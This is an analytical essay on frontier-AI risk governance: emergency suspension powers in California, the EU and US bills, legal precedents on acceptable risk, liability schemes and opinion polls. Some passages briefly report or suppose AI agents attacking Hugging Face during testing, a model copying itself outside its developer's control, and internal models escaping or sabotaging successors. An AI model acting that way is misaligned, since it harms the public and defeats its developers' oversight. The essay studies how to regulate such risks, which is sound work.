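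Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke verifiers' licences and might itself assign verifiers to companies.

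How much this would reduce developers' control over the tolerance depends on what the standards contain. If the state required safeguards to fail against no more than 1 attacker in 100, a verifier would mainly have to design a fair test. If it required only "adequate" safeguards, verifiers would decide what counted as adequate, and companies would have a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

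## Who may order a dangerous model stopped

A government can let developers choose their own risk tolerance and still keep the power to stop a particular model. California's advisers have recommended such a power, and the European Commission already has one. A law creating this power must specify what triggers it, how much proof the government needs and who can use it. These choices determine how much risk the government will allow, whatever tolerance another law states.

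Suppose the law sets the limit at a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and government scientists think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model exceeds it. An official who needs only reasonable suspicion could suspend the model, but one who has to convince a judge that the model probably exceeds the limit would fail. If the danger must also be imminent, even proof that the model exceeds the limit might not be enough, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is ten times the limit but gives nobody a reason to expect a catastrophe this month.

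### What the European Commission can order

The AI Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an inquiry into a general-purpose model by sending a "qualified alert" that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to respond by demanding documents and testing the model, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

If the results raise a serious enough concern, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission judges how bad the risk must be to meet that standard, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent.

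The Commission normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. It cannot itself switch off a model, and its main sanction against a provider that refuses to comply is a fine. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but must comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the measure.

### The June 2026 suspension

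American officials had no comparable statute in June 2026, so they used export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export under American rules, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

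*White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that the government acted over cybersecurity concerns. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day.

Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Export law lets the department impose controls for reasons of national security or foreign policy without estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and it exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review. Commerce therefore didn't have to show how dangerous the models were, or what had made them safe enough by the end of June. Several members of Congress said in the following week that they had not yet received a formal briefing.

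Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the models. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, described the episode as a "de facto licensing regime" and an urgent reason for Congress to legislate. The institute left open whether the decision was wise, because people disagreed about how serious the underlying vulnerability was.

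### The FRONTIER Act

In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would give the commerce secretary an explicit emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the same scale. Because the definition gives no probability, one secretary might consider a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance "material" while the next might require 1 in 20.

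The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, which would bind the developer on receipt. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. It would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

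A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order that no judge ever reviewed. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the secretary when experts reasonably disagree.

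The bill would also prevent the president and every other agency from restricting a frontier model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another suspension like the one in June. Commerce could argue that the prohibition didn't apply if it cited foreign access to sensitive technology, or a security flaw not serious enough to be catastrophic.

The bill sets a different standard for ordinary times. Licensed verification organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. A developer that fell short would have to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier would give an opinion on the plan. But the bill's penalties don't cover the shortfall itself, so unless Commerce's rules made the fixes compulsory, a model could stay in use even if a licensed verifier thought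 its risks outweighed its benefits. The verifier would have to refer the case to the secretary only if it also found the danger imminent.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic would give the decision to a judge. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds California had already adopted. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list of causes is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

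Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No department, agency or officer, including Commerce, could suspend it on its own authority.

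Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon months before the June suspension. Court approval can also be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so in urgent cases.

The outcome would depend largely on what Commerce had to prove. Suppose its experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has copied itself outside its developer's control. Commerce would lose under the usual civil standard, which would require it to show that this was more likely than not. If it had to show only a serious risk that this had happened, the judge would probably suspend the model.

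Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticised the narrow conditions for halting a model. A judge could act on the risk alone, although the headline could suggest that 50 people have to die first. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused damage on this scale. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Commerce would have to persuade the judge that something far worse might soon follow.

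| | European Commission | Export controls, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Systemic risk, where withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | National security or foreign policy | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the limits, from three causes |
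| Evidence | Usually documents and tests | No public finding required | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Enough to persuade the judge |
| Speed | Normally at least ten working days for a reply | Three days after Fable 5's release | Immediate if there is no time for notice | Depends on the court |
| Appeal | EU courts | Very limited | Hearing, then court review of final orders | Presumably a higher federal court |
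| Status | In force | Lifted after 18 days | Not enacted | Private draft |

### Why an emergency trigger does not permit smaller harms

A model that might kill 40 people would fall below the death threshold in both American proposals, but that wouldn't make those deaths lawful. Prosecutors could charge anyone who used the model to kill, and the victims' families could sue the developer. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep enforcing general laws that don't single out AI developers.

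The FRONTIER Act's trigger counts only deaths in a single incident, so a model that contributed to 1,000 deaths one at a time would not meet it, however strong the evidence. This leaves a gap if no other agency has the legal power to suspend the model. An agency with that power could still use it on other grounds, because the secretary's exclusive power covers only imminent catastrophic risk.

Press accounts describe a broader prohibition in Anthropic's draft. If the draft's final wording had no exception for other grounds, a consumer regulator might be able to fine the company over those 1,000 deaths but not suspend the model.

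### What counts as imminent

The word "imminent" could matter more than the figures for deaths and damage. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the catastrophe is far off, so the secretary could act against any model that poses a material risk today. But a court might decide that Congress meant the power only for emergencies in which harm could occur within weeks.

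The two readings lead to opposite results when a risk grows slowly. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of a mass-casualty biological attack, and the chance doubles every six months as more people learn to get round its safeguards. After three years the risk is 64 times as high, but an attack is still very unlikely in any given month, at about 1 in 1,600. The literal reading would let the secretary act as soon as the risk counted as material, whereas the secretary might never be able to act if the attack itself had to be imminent.

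Baker Botts paraphrases the trigger in Anthropic's draft as a "near-term" risk, which suggests the narrower reading. The European Commission would not face this problem, but it would still need evidence that the risk was growing.

A model that a company uses only internally might give much less warning, with very little time between the first visible sign and a loss of control. It has no outside customers to harm, so the main danger is that it escapes or sabotages its successors. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend internal use. It would also require large developers to summarise these risks for Commerce about every three months and to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning about it, though that might be too late.

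The other arrangements cover internal use less well. The AI Act doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, and an export control aimed at foreign nationals would still let American employees use one. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending internal use, according to Business Today. If the judge's power covered only public release and customers' use, then under the bill nobody in the federal government could stop an internal model.

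### Rival proposals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

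A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and require companies to get government approval before developing or releasing certain other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new department could also order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. When a model's safety is uncertain, requiring approval would tend to delay its release, whereas relying on an emergency power tends to keep it available.

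Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. They came close to proposing one, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. The reported dispute was over whether to give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions or only require companies to disclose risks.

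In September the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care could help with slowly growing risks, because Commerce could demand evidence before an emergency. Semafor reported that the senators might introduce the bill within a week, but in October The News International still described it as a draft.

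Much of the opposition is to overriding state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called doing so a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which covered the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte argues that a single national framework gives developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan proposed letting states keep more protective laws, but no revised bill text had appeared by 26 November.

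Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any that pass. If the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

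## Courts as judges of acceptable risk

Anthropic's draft bill would have a federal judge decide whether to suspend a dangerous AI model. Judges rarely have such direct control over a technology. More often they review a limit that a regulator has set, or decide which institution had the authority to set it. They also award damages after accidents, and the prospect of paying damages affects how much risk a company takes.

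### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve, so it did not estimate how many people would die under the old limit.

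In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that benzene posed a "significant risk" at the existing one. He left the agency to decide what was significant, but gave two examples. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that significant.

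Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion with these examples, but OSHA has since adopted one of them as a benchmark, treating a 1 in 1,000 risk over a working life as clearly significant. In 1987 it restored the limit of 1 part per million, after estimating that a working lifetime at the limit then in force would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

The two examples differ by a factor of a million, which leaves many risks between them open to dispute. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers. The examples don't settle whether OSHA could have acted on that figure.

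The justices also disagreed about who should decide. Chief Justice Burger called Congress "the ultimate regulator". Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had improperly let OSHA choose whether to disregard statistical deaths because of the cost of preventing them. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused Stevens of replacing Congress's policy with his own. Marshall had a point, because the provisions Stevens was interpreting do not contain the words "significant risk". Stevens inferred that requirement from the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate".

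Under Stevens's approach, OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not", but the harm itself didn't have to be likely. An AI agency working under a similar statute could suspend a model by showing that it probably carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Stevens also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe, and Congress could do the same for AI.

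His examples are less helpful for catastrophes. Like the NRC's safety goals and the EPA's cancer benchmarks, they concern one person's chance of death and don't account for how many people might die at once.

### Acceptable first, affordable second

Seven years later the federal appeals court in Washington considered the Clean Air Act's requirement of an "ample margin of safety". The EPA had limited emissions of vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, to the lowest level achievable with the best available technology. An environmental group argued that the limit had to be zero because no level was known to be safe. The EPA had estimated that requiring zero emissions of such pollutants would end steelmaking, oil refining and electricity generation from coal and nuclear power.

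The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) rejected both positions. When a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if going lower cost far too much. The court held that the EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It could consider cost and technology only afterwards, when deciding how much further to lower the limit. The judges left the number to the agency, telling it to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".

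The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the EPA called its 1989 rules for benzene emissions its first attempt to satisfy the ruling. The rules presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. According to the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the agency had asked for comments on four ways to define acceptable risk. It could judge each case separately, allow one cancer case a year nationwide, or limit the most exposed person's lifetime risk to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

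Most commenters supported either case-by-case judgement or the limit of 1 in a million, and few supported 1 in 10,000. The EPA nevertheless combined case-by-case judgement with the 1 in 10,000 figure, which it called a benchmark and not "a rigid line". It had also surveyed other risks that people face and found lifetime chances of premature death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, a range wide enough to support almost any limit. The agency still chose the tolerance, although the court had decided the order in which it had to reason.

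The second step let the EPA stop when further safety became very expensive. For example, the EPA required no further controls at plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two industrial chemicals. These plants caused an estimated one cancer case every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, so preventing one case would have cost $60 million even if they removed the whole risk.

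An AI developer that defends a release by showing that it used the best available safeguards makes much the same argument that failed for the EPA in the vinyl chloride case. Those safeguards may still leave a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe. But the ruling interpreted a particular statute, so a court could apply its reasoning to AI only if legislators passed a law with a similar requirement.

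### Deference at the frontiers of science

Courts have been more reluctant to intervene over nuclear power. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger, 2005) describes a utility's 1966 application to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The Atomic Energy Commission later adopted a rule that let its licensing boards ignore the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous nuclear waste. An appeals court found the commission's procedures for making the rule inadequate.

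In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and held that judges generally cannot require more procedures of agencies than the statutes do. The Court added that Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy". The choice might prove wrong, but that was for Congress or the states to judge, and opponents could not reopen it by challenging an agency's rule in court.

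Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the waste rule again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). This time the issue was the assumption that waste sealed in underground salt would never leak. The NRC admitted that water might get in, and called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Its staff had precise figures for some dangers, and estimated that a meteor big enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years.

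The justices upheld the rule. They wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. They stressed that the rule served a limited purpose and that the NRC had deliberately overestimated other releases. But Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, had thought the agency should directly address whether to license any reactors while the waste problem was unsolved, instead of hiding its answer in a table of numbers.

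The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from nuclear power stations. Judges might not have predicted this any better than the NRC did, but their deference left the agency's forecast in place. An AI agency could expect similar deference whether it suspended a model or approved one. *Loper Bright* gave judges the final say on what ambiguous statutes mean, but did not end their deference to agencies on scientific predictions. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

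### Kalkar and Pfizer

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act could constitutionally allow fast breeder reactors at all. These reactors produce more nuclear fuel than they use. A farmer had challenged a permit for one at Kalkar on the lower Rhine.

The judges held that the decision for or against nuclear power affects citizens so deeply that the legislature has to make it, and that the legislature had done so in the Act. The Act required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology but gave no numbers. The court approved because fixed figures might fall behind new knowledge. It also reasoned that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost every technology that needs a permit, so citizens had to bear whatever risk remained after "practical reason" had ruled out damage, as a burden of living in society.

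Politicians later changed their minds, as the ruling allowed them to. The state government withheld the final permits, and the federal government abandoned the finished reactor in 1991.

The *Kalkar* ruling offers AI developers limited support. German citizens had to accept the residual risk of nuclear power because their legislature had approved the technology and required strict precautions first. Where no legislature has set a standard for frontier AI, that reasoning does not oblige the public to accept whatever risk developers leave. German judges can also object when the legislature leaves too much open. In 2021 they held a climate law partly unconstitutional because it did not adequately specify how emissions should fall after 2030, but they let the legislature decide how to reduce them.

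The EU's Court of First Instance divided responsibility in a similar way in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 EU governments had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because they feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first asked for action. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

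The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that the EU's political institutions had to determine the "critical probability threshold" and the seriousness of harm beyond which a risk was "no longer acceptable for society". Scientific committees had expertise but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. The institutions could reject their advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. They could not insist on zero risk or act on a purely hypothetical danger, but they did not have to wait for proof.

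If the European Commission withdrew an AI model, judges following *Pfizer* would probably ask whether the Commission had real evidence of danger, such as tests in which the model helped people make a pathogen. They would be unlikely to demand the proof Stevens required for benzene, that the danger was more probable than not. European officials could therefore act earlier than American officials on the same evidence. The *Pfizer* court described the decision as choosing a probability threshold and left that choice to politicians, but EU governments had never published a threshold for virginiamycin, so the public could not tell what risk they had accepted.

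### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to start up near Geneva. They feared it would produce tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that built the machine, answered that cosmic rays had been causing equally energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

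The judge dismissed the case that September without having to decide who was right. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project, so she found that the American environmental law behind the suit did not apply. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case could not proceed, calling the danger speculative and noting that an order against the US government would not stop a machine in Europe.

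The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the collider in 2010 because the complainant had not explained coherently how the disaster could happen. The judges held that even the possible destruction of the Earth did not remove that requirement, because otherwise anyone could stop a research project by imagining a terrible enough result.

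A claim about AI might get further. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge an EPA rule because the rule created a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 for the group's members. The hypothetical model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, which fell within the EPA's benchmarks, would expose each person to almost twice that lifetime risk. But the Supreme Court has since become stricter about claims based on probabilities, and people suing a developer would also have to identify a law it had broken.

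A judge who did reach the substance of the collider case would have faced what the law professor Eric Johnson calls "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction". In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson considers how a court could handle it. Judges usually compare the harm from granting an injunction with the harm from refusing one. If the end of the world counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every benefit, and the plaintiff always wins. The defendant could likewise claim an infinite loss from stopping the research, because it might one day save humanity. Treating the loss as finite avoids this problem, but the judge would still need to estimate its probability and could hardly check the physics.

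Johnson suggests that judges examine the people and reasoning behind a safety claim. They can ask whether the theory is stable, whether the calculations could contain mistakes, whether group loyalty or wishful thinking might have affected the work, and whether the scientists had a stake in the result. The collider's defenders had changed their argument over the years. Physicists first thought that such machines could not make black holes. After new theories suggested that they might, the main reassurance became that the black holes would evaporate, and later that even stable ones would be harmless. Many of the people who assessed the risk worked for CERN.

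These questions suit courts, which regularly assess witnesses whose expertise they lack. They also work well for AI, where a judge could ask why a developer had dropped a threshold shortly before a model reached it, or whether anyone outside the company had tested the safeguards. The answers would help the judge decide how far to trust a risk estimate of 1 in a million. But if the judge concluded that the true figure might be 1 in 10,000, Johnson's questions would not settle whether that risk was too high.

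### The tolerance implied by liability

Courts more often deal with risk after somebody has been hurt. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame when its unattended barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. He reasoned that a precaution is owed when its burden *B* is less than the probability of the accident *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

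Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $100 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. This lowers the expected damage by $90 million a year, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't use the safeguard. A second safeguard, also costing $20 million a year, would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, but the developer can leave it out because it saves only another $9 million.

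The formula therefore sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, although no legislator or judge chose that number. The tolerance depends on the cost of safeguards and the size of the loss. If the attack would do $1 trillion in damage, the second safeguard would save $90 million, and the developer would have to add it too.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the first example, the developer would face $10 million a year in expected damages after adding the first safeguard, and would have to consider whether the model was still worth releasing. Courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

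Companies may also have a legal reason not to disclose their risk tolerance. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily if the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A developer that wrote down a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would give plaintiffs useful evidence for trial. A legislature that wanted companies to state their tolerance might have to limit how lawyers could use those statements.

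### AI cases so far

No published judgment appears to have applied negligence law to a catastrophic risk from AI. The nearest cases concern harm to individuals. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. For claims about the app's design, the judge treated it as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how safe the app should have been.

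In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their suit bears more directly on how companies choose their tolerance for risk, because they allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to release it before a Google product. If a court found that competition had led a developer to skip reasonable tests, lawyers could make the same argument after a cyberattack or a pandemic.

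A revised EU directive on defective products will give European victims a clearer route to compensation. It covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or property damage will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Judges will decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a great deal for AI.

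### Losses that nobody can pay

The threat of damages may not be enough to make a company adopt a safeguard that the Hand formula requires, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. In the example above, the first safeguard saves society $90 million a year, but it saves the owners of a start-up worth $10 billion only $9 million and costs them $20 million. A rich company would have just as little financial reason to adopt it if victims could trace only one attack in ten to its model. A developer whose model killed everyone would pay no damages, because no one would survive to sue.

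Legislatures sometimes limit the damages courts can award. In 1957 Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents to encourage private companies to build reactors. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, by then $560 million, in 1978. The Court accepted that victims of a very large accident could have to depend on Congress for any further help.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. He would also apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI systems and require developers to carry insurance.

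Suppose an AI agent escapes its limits and does $10 million in damage, and experts think the same flaw carried a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. If a court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $8 billion. If a developer with this flaw could expect four such accidents, the court should add $2 billion to the ordinary damages for each one. A developer that knew this in advance would have a strong reason to fix the flaw, even if it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

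American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, as Weil acknowledges. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the ordinary damages. In 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A statute could remove the need to prove malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

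Weil's scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because a developer whose first serious failure is a catastrophe would have paid no damages beforehand. And if the chance of extinction in the example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, the award would rise from $2 billion to $200 billion. A judge or jury would have to choose between those figures with no record of past catastrophes to guide them.

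Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, would give courts a smaller role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that developers certified by a government-authorised private body should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California considered a similar exchange in early versions of SB 813. Such protection would give developers more certainty, but the certifying body would then decide how much risk was acceptable, and victims could no longer ask a jury to disagree in those cases.

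Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would keep the financial pressure on developers without waiting for an accident or a successful lawsuit. Developers would have to buy cover from the government for catastrophes that no private insurer could pay for, at a price that rose with the risk. Surveys of experts, including the developers, would supply the risk estimates. A company could reduce its fee by making its models safer. Somebody would still have to decide what value to put on the lives at risk, and whether a company willing to pay the fee should be free to take the risk.

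## Surveys, referendums and citizens' panels

The people who would bear the risk could help decide how much of it to tolerate. An opinion poll records what a sample of them think, usually without giving them time to learn about the subject. A referendum gives every voter a say and can bind the government, but voters can only choose among the options on the ballot. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgement. Its members learn more about the subject than most voters, but there may be only a few dozen of them.

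### What people tell pollsters

Most polls about AI ask whether people are worried, but a 2025 survey of 933 Australians asked how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half would reject even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, uses it to argue for regulation.

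The answer about delay doesn't show that 80 per cent would accept a risk of 0.5 per cent. Someone who thinks any risk above 1 in a million is intolerable would still prefer 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

Ninety-four per cent of the Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year by Noetel's figures. The risk of catastrophe this standard allows depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. An average of 150 deaths a year would allow a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people about every seven years, which few respondents can have had in mind. For a catastrophe that killed a billion people, the same average would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 6.7 million.

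Pollsters have also asked who should be in charge. Only 23 per cent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When made to choose, 74 per cent worried that the government would regulate too little and 26 per cent that it would regulate too much. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), based on a poll of 2,010 Australians, also describes the public as looking to government to manage the risks. But only 9 per cent had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, so their support is for government control in general, not for any particular body.

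The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. They may still disagree about what would count as proof. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the questions deserve a close reading.

Wording matters even when pollsters ask people to estimate a risk instead of saying how much risk they would tolerate. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25 per cent of 3,543 Australians believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. In an earlier survey, described in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about a third thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years.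 Anyone who thinks extinction is moderately likely should also agree that there is a risk of it, so Roy Morgan's figure ought to be the larger one. The earlier survey's longer period probably explains some of the difference, and the wording may explain the rest.

People's estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave an example in a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. When researchers asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 2 per cent. When they first gave people examples of very unlikely events and let them answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. Many people who answer in percentages probably never consider values between 0 and 1 per cent.

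People can also judge a risk as greater because it is expressed in larger numbers. The psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told that it kills 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Experts' figures add to the confusion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug.

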